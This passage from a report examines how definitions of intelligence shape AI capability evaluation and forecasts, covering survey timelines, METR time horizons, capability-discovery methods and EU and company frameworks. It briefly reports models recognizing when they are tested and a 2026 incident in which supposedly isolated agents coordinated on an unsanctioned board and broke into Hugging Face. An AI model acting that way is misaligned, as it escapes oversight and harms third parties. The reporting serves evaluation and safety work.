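### Were these abilities foreseen?

The cases do not fit neatly into three boxes, but the table gives the main reason that standard tests missed each ability.

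| Ability | Main reason | Foreseen? | Predicted by general scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning step by step | Not elicited | Partly | No |
| Finding flaws in software and ciphers | Ceiling | Yes | In direction only |
| Locating photographs | Excluded | Partly | Poorly |
| Naming anonymous authors | Excluded | Partly | In direction only |
| Recognizing a test | Excluded | Yes | Yes, in open-weight models |
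| Solving problems in large groups | Excluded, if the definition covers one system | Unclear | Partly |

Two of the six abilities were clearly foreseeable, because people had written about them in advance. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* links evaluation awareness to warnings from 2019 and 2022 that an AI system might understand its own training. In 2025, before Mythos Preview existed, Hendrycks and colleagues defined an AI capable of serious cyberattacks.

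For three other abilities, researchers knew the task but not how easily a general model would do it. Some had trained models to write out their working before Wei and colleagues got models to do so with a prompt. Others had built systems to work out where photos were taken. Statistical studies of disputed authorship go back at least to 1964, although later ones often gave the computer a short list of possible authors.

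General scores were least useful for judging step-by-step reasoning. Under the usual prompts, scores on many reasoning problems barely rose as models grew, so larger models seemed unlikely to reason much better. When prompts included worked examples, scores rose steeply with model size.

Scores were a better guide to models' ability to recognize tests. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that this ability improves predictably with model size, following a power law. OpenAI also had some warning before the Navier–Stokes result. The company tried the prize problems after its new model's benchmark scores jumped and rumors spread that other people had solved two of them. The high scores suggested that the attempt was worthwhile, but nobody could have predicted the result from them.

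The clearest contrast is in the authorship study, where Desai and colleagues also asked models whether a person or an AI had written a text and whose ideas it contained. Across 61 models, accuracy on this task correlated at 0.94 with Epoch AI's index of general capability. But models that were almost equally good at spotting AI prose differed in how well they could name a particular author.

| Model | Accuracy at spotting AI prose | Anonymous reviewers named |
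|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 94% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93% | 49% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 93% | 38% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 71% | 5% |

The weakest model overall was also the worst at naming people, so general ability probably matters. But general ability doesn't easily explain why Fable 5.2 named more than twice as many reviewers as GPT-6.1 Sol. One plausible reason is that the companies trained their models on different text.

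Skill at locating photos was even harder to predict. GPT-5.5 Pro averaged 1,163 points on the championship rounds, while the ordinary GPT-5.5 averaged 3,815. Many of the low scores in that study came from models not answering, so the ranking may reflect their caution as much as their knowledge of the world.

### How strong is the evidence about definitions?

Four of the six cases involve exclusion, but they are weaker evidence than the table suggests. To show that a definition caused an oversight, researchers would need both a record of test-makers leaving out an ability because they did not consider it intelligence and evidence that the ability was already there. The talent searches that ignored spatial ability come close to this standard, but none of the AI cases does.

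Photo location is the weakest of the single-model cases because most broad definitions include vision and general knowledge, and a test-maker could have combined them in a photo task without changing the definition. Perhaps nobody thought of it, or people thought specialists were already covering the subject. Researchers had a dataset for test recognition in the same year that Claude 3 Opus made its remark, so any oversight was short. The Navier–Stokes result shows that tests of one agent can miss what a group does, but a stronger model working alone might also have found the proof.

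Identifying a text's author is the best example of an ability found outside the standard tests. The ability is strong, a large study has confirmed it on unpublished text, and two of the main families of definition give a reason to leave it out. It may have gone unnoticed only briefly, though. Piper noticed it soon after the release of Opus 4.7, and the previous version had wrongly named another writer when she gave it one of the same passages.

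The cases therefore moderately support the claim that lists of ordinary human abilities give test-makers little reason to check for skills that few people have. They only weakly support the stronger claim that a different definition would have revealed these skills sooner. They also cannot show how common such oversights are, because they include only abilities that someone has noticed.

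## How does the definition change forecasts of AI?

A forecast about AI needs a defined end point, such as machines being able to do every job. The choice of definition can move the forecast date by decades, even when forecasters agree about the technology. It can also affect how much they expect AI to change the world and which signs of progress they watch.

### Two similar questions, 69 years apart

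In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked 1,714 of them when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked another 774 when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. They told both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work where being human is an advantage, such as jury service.

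The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. Each researcher gave three points, for example the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's points, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%, so these dates are not the median answers.

The order of the two dates is odd. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every occupation too. Yet the same pattern appeared in all three surveys in the series. (The 2016 date for occupations comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which gives it as 122 years away.)

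| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Grace and colleagues do not know why people forecast later dates for automating occupations than for automating tasks, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific occupations may make full automation seem further off. People may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task."

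Some researchers may have ignored the instruction to disregard adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes the later date as requiring economic deployment, which the question explicitly excluded. If specialists with time to study the question can misread it, some busy researchers probably did too.

Averaging researchers' forecasts can turn a modest difference in interpretation into a large difference in dates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 11 of 20 researchers are certain machines will reach the goal by 2047 and nine are certain they never will. The average reaches 55% in 2047. If two of the 11 switch to "never", the average stops at 45% and doesn't reach 50% at any date. In the real survey, the dates for a 10% chance were much closer together than those for a 50% chance, at 2027 for tasks and 2037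 for occupations.

The form of the question also changed the forecasts, even when the definition stayed the same. Half the participants gave a year for each probability, and the other half gave a probability for each of several years. The 50% date for machines that can do every task was 17 years away in the first group and 34 years away in the second.

AI Impacts, the research project behind the surveys, reanalysed the forecasts in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* The reanalysis pools the answers for the two definitions with equal weight. It reports a 20% chance of full automation becoming feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, and recommends quoting two such points instead of a single year. This is good advice, but pooling the answers hides the effect of the wording.

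*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) used an easier end point for a 2019 survey. It defined human-level machine intelligence as machines collectively doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Machines that could do everything except plumbing and surgery might meet that definition, but not the one that requires every task.

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, with 1,580 researchers, and summed up their expectations as "sooner than we thought" in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a newer monthly survey of experts and the public about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects. Asking about these separately makes people less likely to confuse what AI can do with what companies will use it for.

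### What Legg and Hassabis mean by AGI

Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, both think AGI could arrive within a few years, but they define AGI differently.

Shane Legg gives different forecasts for two levels of AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, and he put the chance of reaching it by 2028 at 50%. Full AGI covers the entire range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies, and he expected it three to six years after minimal AGI.

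Hassabis said in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away, which would mean 2028 or 2029. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. As a test, Hassabis has proposed training a system only on knowledge from before 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. (A Chinese article, 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, gives the cutoff as 1901 and the goal as Einstein's discoveries of 1905.)

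Hassabis's AGI is therefore much closer to Legg's full AGI than to his minimal AGI. If minimal AGI arrives in 2028, Legg expects full AGI between 2031 and 2034. Hassabis thus expects a similar achievement several years earlier than Legg does, although their forecasts look almost identical in a headline. The comparison is rough, because Legg gives minimal AGI only a 50% chance of arriving by 2028.

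The Einstein test is also narrower than Hassabis's definition. Hardly anyone could pass it, so failing it would not show that a system lacked ordinary human abilities. A system that passed might still be unable to comfort a patient or remember last week's instructions. The test is more useful as a measure of original thought, which Hassabis considers missing from current benchmarks.

Other forecasters use an even wider range of end points. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) rounds up forecasts that people revised in November 2026 and includes a section called "Time Until What?" The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence by 2030, while the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI systems could take over within six to 12 months. A takeover would not necessarily require a system that can do everything people do, so someone could consistently expect one before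 AGI in Hassabis's sense.

### Book learning and the human range

A definition can also distort what people expect AI to do once it arrives. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) that the word "intelligence" makes people think of book learning, such as skill at calculus or chess. They then contrast it with charm, cunning or enthusiasm, although those come from the brain too. People who think this way imagine a very intelligent machine as a brilliant professor, whom a good politician could easily outmaneuver.

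In daily life we compare people with one another, so we treat a dull person and Einstein as the two ends of intelligence. Yudkowsky pointed out that the two are much closer to each other than either is to a chimpanzee. The *g* factor captures only differences among people, so it leaves out what nearly all people share and no chimpanzee has, including the ability to invent tools and organize large groups. Someone who thinks only of the human range will underrate the social, strategic and inventive abilities that gave our species its power.

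This view also affects forecasts of timing. Suppose that on some scale, with invented numbers, a chimpanzee scores 60, a dull person 98 and a brilliant one 102, and AI gains ten points a year. AI would take nearly four years to get from the chimpanzee to the dull person, and then about five months to pass the brilliant one. People who judged AI by human standards would see little progress for years and then a sudden leap.

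AI's history only partly fits this picture. Chess programs were beating amateurs in the 1960s but did not beat the world champion until 1997, so they took three decades to cross the human range. And if Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that intelligence has no single linear scale, an AI can be above the human range in one ability and below it in another.

Yudkowsky's point about book learning holds up better as a warning. A test battery full of exam questions does not measure persuasion or planning against an opponent, and a reader who equates the score with intelligence may overlook those abilities. But the bias can work differently among experts. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers to name an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over, the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by healthcare practitioners with 56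 and managers with 49. These researchers evidently did not assume that book learning would be easy for machines. Some may also have reasoned that people would need AI researchers until the end.

A common objection to arguments like Yudkowsky's is that they make intelligent machines powerful by definition. If intelligence means whatever achieves goals, as in Legg and Hutter's account, then a vastly more intelligent machine will achieve vastly more. But nobody has yet shown that a particular machine will be intelligent in that sense. It might beat everyone at every mental test and still fail to achieve its goals because it lacked money, allies, laboratory results or time. If a medical trial has to follow patients for five years, for example, a more intelligent designer can't make it finish sooner.

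François Chollet argued in 2017 that what a mind can achieve depends heavily on its circumstances and on the tools and knowledge its civilization has built. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor likewise distinguish an AI system's capability from its power to change its surroundings, and argue that people can limit that power without limiting its capability.

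Yudkowsky can reply that humans dominate chimpanzees however we define intelligence. That dominance shows that better brains can lead to enormous power, but not how quickly, since people with brains much like ours lived for tens of thousands of years before anyone built a city. The main disagreement is therefore about how much of human power comes from individual minds and how much from accumulated knowledge and cooperation. AI systems complicate this, because they start with much of that knowledge and can work in groups of thousands. A forecaster who expects an AI to gain great power still has to explain how it would do so, because a broad definition of intelligence doesn't explain that.

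### What a time horizon covers

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a system can complete half the time, has become one of the most closely watched measures of AI progress. To calculate it, METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to AI systems and fits a curve for each one:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log₂ H − log₂ t)))

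Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, H is the system's time horizon, and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance of success is 50%. For recent systems, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, which makes b about 0.6. A system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours should then succeed on about 92% of one-hour tasks and 23% of 64-hour tasks.

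A 16-hour horizon means that the system succeeds about half the time on test tasks that take people 16 hours, though it may finish them much faster than a person would. The result does not extend to everything that takes people two working days, because the test tasks covered a narrow range of work. METR's original set had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Software could score nearly all of them automatically, and few depended on other people or on knowledge of a particular workplace. The human times were also measured on people who were new to the tasks, and someone who knows a piece of software well can often fix it several times as fast.

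Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of tasks. In mid-2024, the best models had time horizons of less than half an hour on METR's tasks. But *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found that models from the same period succeeded about 60% of the time on office-style tasks that take people about an hour and a half. The study used text-based tasks from a US government catalog of occupations, and experienced workers judged the results. Both figures are correct, but a forecaster who extended one trend would expect AI to complete tasks that take people a full day much sooner than one who extended the other.

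METR's measure is also reaching its upper limit, because its task set contains few tasks long enough to challenge the newest systems. In February 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a plausible range of six to 98 hours. Such a wide range makes it hard for forecasters to tell whether progress has sped up or slowed down.

A deeper limit is that the definition measures a task by how long a person takes, so it cannot measure abilities that people do not have. For example, nobody can say how many hours an ordinary professional would need to identify a stranger from one anonymous review. The time horizon could therefore double several times without showing whether AI had that skill.

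Even within METR's field, abilities can improve at different rates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares forecasts with results on five benchmarks. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was almost exactly right, at 40% against an actual 40.7%. The median forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 20 percentage points too low. Someone who followed only mathematics that year would have had no reason to think AI was improving faster than forecast.

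Mertens and colleagues provide the best evidence that such surprises are uncommon. They collected more than 60,000 evaluations of over 6,000 work tasks and found little sign of "crashing waves," in which AI suddenly becomes good at a narrow group of tasks. Progress looked more like a rising tide. Success on tasks that take an hour and a half went from about 60% in spring 2024 to over 70% in summer 2025. This is strong evidence that sudden jumps are not the usual pattern in text-based office work. It is weaker evidence about unusual abilities, because the tasks came from a catalog of what people already do for a living, and the study included only those a language model could plausibly attempt.

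### Wrong about the definition or about the speed?

Forecasters may have been wrong about AI because they defined it badly, or because they defined it well but expected it to improve too slowly. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, offers a way to check in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), where he compares forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own, with what happened.

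| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Three hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
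| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

Most of these errors cannot have come from the definition of intelligence. A FrontierMath score means the same thing to everyone, and the forecasters knew which test they were predicting. They expected the score to rise more slowly than it did. Todd says he was unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and often guessed halfway between the fast trend and the older one.

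He also misjudged how percentages grow. On many tests, early progress is closer to repeated doubling than to adding a fixed amount. If a score rises from 2% to 4%, four more gains of two points bring it to only 12%, while four more doublings bring it to 64%. No score can keep doubling as it nears 100%, but a forecaster who expects two more points at each step will be far too cautious.

Mathematical research is the exception where the definition probably mattered. In the 2024 survey by AI Impacts, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He admits that he expected FrontierMath scores to rise more slowly, and that he thought there might be a larger gap between solving hard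 problems with known answers and having genuinely new ideas. In the second mistake, he treated original insight as a separate ability that the benchmark did not measure, but it turned out to be much closer to the tested ability than he thought.

Todd knew that the test left something out, but gave the omission too much weight. A forecaster can therefore go wrong by assuming that a benchmark covers everything or by assuming that AI must be far behind in any ability the benchmark leaves out.

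Todd's list is not a random sample of forecasts, and a few people expected too much. *AI 2027*, a well-known 2025 scenario, described AI automating its own development and reaching superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's actual rate was about $65 billion, according to Todd. Calling a forecast "overhyped" or "underestimated" can hide that it was too fast on one measure and too slow on another.

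### Moving the standard after each success

Forecasts of AI are hard to score if the definition of the predicted milestone changes. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people redefine "real intelligence" whenever a machine meets the old definition, to keep something special for humans. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* gives the example of chess, which seemed less important to intelligence after Deep Blue won. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as intelligent if a judge could not tell it from a person in a written conversation. GPT-4.5 passed such a test in 2025, and the result got little news coverage.

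People have kept changing which abilities a machine must show as AI solves harder problems. Shortly after AI systems helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) argued that a post-human "singularity" had not arrived, because people still chose what to work on, supplied the first strategies and interpreted the results. These differences are real, but few people in 2020 would have named setting the research agenda as the ability a machine had to show.

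Changing the standard is sometimes right, as when Deep Blue's win showed that chess was a poor test of general ability in a machine. It is harder to defend dropping a test only because a machine passed it, without showing what the machine still cannot do. A reasonable safeguard is to write down in advance what result would count and what further result would show that the test was misleading.

Large sums can depend on how AGI is defined. Under an agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI announced in October 2025, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, and a panel of experts would have to verify any claim that it had. The definition in OpenAI's charter leaves the panel to decide what counts as "most" economically valuable work and whose performance to compare the system with. The computer scientist Andrew Ng proposed a new version of Turing's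 test in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), partly because AGI had become a term of hype. Any such test makes a claim of AGI easier to check, but a company's system could pass it without meeting other people's definitions.

### Forecasting effects instead

Some forecasters set intelligence aside and predict what AI will do to the world. *Beyond the AI Hype*, by the European think tank CFG, lists several such definitions of transformative AI. One requires AI to account for most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages. Another requires it to drive scientific discovery enough to cause a change comparable to the industrial revolution. A third requires an irreversible shift in power or security, for instance through autonomous weapons. Microsoft has used a financial threshold of $100 billion in profit.

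These definitions are useful to anyone worried about overlooked abilities, because if AI takes over half of all wages, it does not matter whether the skills responsible were on anyone's list. Statisticians can also check wages and jobs without agreeing on what intelligence is. Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote "AGI is not a milestone," continue to focus on AI's effects in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025).

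AI's effects depend on much more than what it can do. A mediocre system with a billion paying customers might earn $100 billion, while a brilliant one would earn nothing if its makers gave it away. Laws, prices, habits and the cost of reorganizing a company can all delay an effect for years. Two people could therefore agree about what next year's models will be able to do but disagree about how AI will affect work. A Carnegie Endowment study of this debate describes a "patient" camp, which includes Narayanan and Kapoor, that expects AI to displace and complement labor over several decades. An "alarmed" camp, which includes Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, expects large and rapid harm to workers.

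The forecasting record also suggests that people should predict abilities and effects separately. Open Philanthropy analyzed forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus and found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but somewhat overestimated economic indicators. Todd's comparison shows part of the same pattern. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026, but the systems improved much faster than they had predicted. Checking only their GDP forecasts would not have revealed this error.

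Effects also give poor early warning. Anthropic's model could weaken a proposed signature standard within days, but that ability would appear in economic statistics only after the standard was in use and someone had exploited the flaw.

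## How can evaluators look for abilities they have not thought of?

If evaluators learn of an AI system's ability only from its effect on wages or crime figures, it is too late to warn anyone. A standard test can reveal abilities earlier, but only those it was designed to measure. Evaluators can search for other abilities in several ways, but all of them rely on some assumption about intelligence, because someone has to decide where to look and what counts as a discovery.

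### Letting experts explore

The simplest method is to give a model to people who know a subject well and let them try whatever seems interesting. An expert starts with a hunch, changes the prompt or the tools when the model fails, and follows up anything surprising. If the result looks real, researchers can run a larger test with proper controls. For example, the work on anonymous authors began with Kelsey Piper pasting in her own drafts and progressed to a study of 15,136 reviews.

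Evaluators mainly need expert time, and some abilities take a lot of it to find. Anthropic's researcher had to repeat an instruction over several days before Claude Mythos Preview improved the attack on weakened AES. An evaluator who spent only an afternoon on it would have concluded that the model couldn't do it.

Experts also tend to look for abilities that would impress them in a colleague. A cryptographer will try ciphers and a chemist will try syntheses, so this method reflects each profession's idea of what is difficult. It works less well for abilities that no profession requires. Recognizing thousands of strangers from their prose is one example, and a journalist was the one who thought to test it.

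### Having one model test another

In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) had a model search for abilities. Their "scientist" model sees a random sample of tasks from an archive, which at first holds only trivial ones such as repeating a greeting. It proposes a new kind of task and writes the code for it, including the instructions and a scoring rule. It also checks how easily the "subject" model solves the task and adjusts the difficulty. It then compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive and drops it unless it is "interestingly new." The subject tries each remaining task several times, and the task joins the archive. Consistent success is recorded as an ability and consistent failure as a weakness.

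When GPT-4o, a model from 2024, filled both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks at about 10 cents each. GPT-4o solved a logic riddle with 17 clues that Lu and colleagues could not find online, but it left "dog" in a sentence when told to change it to "cat."

People who reviewed the tasks judged 92.2% of them clear and valid. The automatic scores mostly agreed with human judgments (an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect), but they were slightly too high, and agreement fell on tasks that people rated very difficult. This weakness matters because an unsuspected ability may well show up only on a very difficult task. The experiments also used only text tasks answered in a single turn, so they did not test what the model could do with tools over several hours.

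The tasks fell into 25 groups, including puzzles, programming, advanced mathematics, creative writing and legal texts. All were already familiar subjects for AI tests, so the study is better evidence that the method finds odd weaknesses with little effort than that it finds abilities nobody suspected.

Changing the scientist made a large difference, even with the same subject. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 proposed tasks for GPT-4o, 5,000 rounds produced 2,873 new tasks in 46 groups. One task was to invent a language for a species that echolocates. The method counts something as an ability only if the scientist rates it as interesting and can turn it into a scored task. Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientists, which should help, although models trained on much of the same internet text may overlook the same abilities.

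### Studying use and incidents

Users try things that no evaluator would think of. Developers can collect their complaints, read public forums and look for unusual patterns in usage records, then test anything surprising under controlled conditions. This work has to continue after release because, as Epoch AI points out, testing before release cannot set an upper limit on what a system can do if it improves through repeated attempts.

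Incidents can reveal abilities that a company did not think to test for. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Testing a single agent could not have shown that hundreds would organize themselves this way.

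OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused some of its training for two weeks and extended its monitoring to all training and evaluation in which its stronger models use tools. Simple detectors now check the model at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

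Relying on incident reports assumes that an important ability will leave a trace that someone notices and reports. A break-in leaves one, but a manager who uses a model to identify an anonymous critic has good reason to keep quiet, and the critic may never find out how it happened. Incident reports also arrive after the harm, so they can only help prevent later cases.

### Trying whole jobs

Evaluators can also give a system an entire job instead of a list of tasks. They provide the tools and authority an employee would have, judge the results, and read the records to find out what went well or badly. Epoch AI describes two examples. The Remote Labor Index takes real projects from freelancing platforms, and people grade the AI's work against work a human delivered. Andon Café is a real café that an AI agent owns and operates.

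Evaluators who test performance on a whole job have to choose the job, but they do not have to name the abilities it requires. Someone who runs a café may have to replace a late delivery of milk, calm an angry customer and notice that the cakes are not selling, even if no evaluator thought to test for those things.

But testing a whole job is slow and expensive, and one café provides only one result. If the café makes money, the reason could be good management or a good location. Epoch AI expects many such trials to be repeated case studies rather than traditional benchmarks, which seems realistic.

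Whole-job trials rest on the same assumption as the paid-work definition, that the abilities worth finding are those someone pays for. They also use jobs that people designed for other people. For example, a system could run a café for years without anyone learning that it can find weaknesses in ciphers.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also study the activity inside a model instead of its answers. They did this when they used classifiers to separate test prompts from real ones, but they had to specify that difference before they could look for it.

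A more exploratory method splits the model's activity into many recurring patterns without using labels. Researchers then read the texts that trigger each pattern and guess what it represents. If only one columnist's work triggered a pattern, for example, researchers would have good reason to test whether the model can identify authors.

Looking for abilities in a model's internal patterns requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack, and a lot of work to interpret the patterns. It also assumes that an ability corresponds to a pattern that people can recognize and name. An unfamiliar ability might be spread over thousands of patterns that are each meaningless to a person. Even a clear pattern shows only that the model registers something, so researchers still need to test what the model can do with it.

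### Estimating what remains unseen

After any of these searches, evaluators will want to know how much they have missed. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good worked on a similar problem while breaking German codes in the Second World War. Their method, now called Good–Turing estimation, relies on the discoveries that have turned up only once:

chance that the next probe shows something new ≈ n₁ / N

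Here N is the number of probes so far, and n₁ is the number of abilities that exactly one probe has revealed. Suppose evaluators run 200 probes, each of which reveals one ability. They find 40 distinct abilities, 12 of them only once. The chance that the next probe reveals a new ability is then about 12/200, or 6%.

We can see why by setting aside one of the 200 probes at random and treating it as the next one. It would show something new only if none of the other 199 had revealed the same ability, which is true of 12 of the 200 probes.

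The 6% describes future probes, and says little about how many abilities are missing, because a great many rare abilities could share that 6%. Ecologists use a related formula to estimate the minimum number of species they have not yet seen:

minimum number unseen ≈ n₁² / (2 × n₂)

Here n₂ is the number of abilities seen exactly twice. If the evaluators saw eight abilities exactly twice, the result is 144/16 = 9, for a total of at least about 49.

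Both formulas assume that future probes will come from the same source as past ones. When the same testers think up all the probes, the estimate leaves out any ability they would never think to test. For example, if none of them would ever ask a model to name an anonymous author, that ability won't appear in their first 200 probes or their next 2,000. A low estimate may therefore only mean that the testers have run out of ideas.

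A second team provides a better check. Suppose people from a different background run 200 probes on the same model and also find 40 abilities, but only 20 are on the first team's list. Fifty of their probes revealed the other 20, so the chance that one of this team's probes would reveal an ability missing from the first list was 25%, far above 6%.

The overlap also allows a new estimate of the total. The first team had found half of what the second team found. If the two searches were independent, the first team had probably found about half of all the abilities, which puts the total at 80 instead of 49. The two lists together contain 60 abilities, so about 20 remain unseen. Even this estimate may be too low, because two teams that read the same papers will miss many of the same abilities.

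The estimate also depends on what counts as one ability. Suppose six of the 12 abilities that appeared once were each locating photos from a different country. If evaluators treat these as a single ability, it has appeared six times, n₁ falls to six, and the estimate drops to 3%.

Lu and colleagues found that about 20% of the tasks GPT-4o proposed still counted as new after 5,000 rounds. This suggests that much was left to find, but the 20% figure is not a Good–Turing estimate, because the proposals were meant to differ from earlier ones and GPT-4o also judged which tasks were new.

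### What do the EU and the leading companies require?

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may demonstrate compliance by following a code of practice or by other means, and the European Commission's powers to enforce the rules were due to begin in August 2026.

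Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the code. A company that signs the code must first identify the large-scale risks of its model. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company must also consider others, drawing on examples such as risks to privacy and democratic processes. It must then evaluate the model for each identified risk, and these evaluations must include open-ended testing "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties."

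Companies that sign the code must therefore do open-ended testing, but only for the risks they have listed. Someone exploring the risk of cyberattacks might well discover an unfamiliar way of hacking, but would have no reason to test whether a model can identify anonymous authors unless the company had already listed privacy as a risk. The code also sets no minimum amount of open-ended testing, though it suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

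Qualified outsiders must also test the model, unless the company cannot find any or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. A model qualifies for this second exemption only if it scores no higher than the earlier one, apart from minor differences, on short benchmarks of general and risk-specific abilities, and the company knows of no other reason to think the risk has grown. These conditions are sensible for known dangers but protect only weakly against unknown ones, because a model with an ordinary total score can still have an unusually strong ability.

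The code may do more to uncover surprises after release. Companies must monitor how their models behave in use and give enough independent evaluators free access to them. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules and publish what they find. Companies must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, and a disruption of critical infrastructure within two. Someone still has to look for patterns in this information, but in 2025 the experts who led the drafting of the chapter warned that nobody at the EU's AI Office had the job of scanning the frontier of AI development. They called for a unit to do it.

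The companies' own frameworks also start from lists. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of how the company complies with the code and with a California law, covers the same four risks. It describes evaluations that test "the specific threats and risk scenarios" the company has identified, and it includes red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model do something dangerous. It does not mention open-ended testing, although a summary may leave things out. OpenAI also treats the result of one attempt to elicit an ability as a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* adds research categories for emerging abilities, but someone still has to name each category.

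In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which now includes regular risk reports and outside review. In its record of changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that it is becoming harder to show that a model has not crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, and that the decision involves more subjective judgment than the company would like. If an ability that Anthropic has named and tested for is that hard to rule out, a risk report can offer little assurance about abilities nobody has named. Google DeepMind's framework, which Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists as version 3.0, also sets thresholds for named dangers.

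A framework on METR's website, which follows the structure of the EU code, covers the search for unexpected abilities more explicitly, with separate sections on exploratory evaluation, open-ended red-teaming and what to do with the findings. A company that adopted those sections would at least have to say who did this work and what they found.

### The costs of an open search

Checking for many abilities produces false discoveries. Suppose evaluators check for 1,000 possible abilities, of which the model has 20. Each check has an 80% chance of detecting an ability the model has, and a 5% chance of a false positive when the model lacks the ability. The evaluators would report about 16 real abilities and 49 false ones, so about three-quarters of their discoveries would be wrong.

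If evaluators retest all 65 candidates with new questions, about 13 real abilities and two or three false ones will remain. The second round takes little extra work and removes most of the false ones, but it also discards about three real ones. How strict evaluators should be depends on the harm each kind of error could do. A false alarm about poetry wastes an afternoon, but missing an ability to attack power grids could be disastrous.

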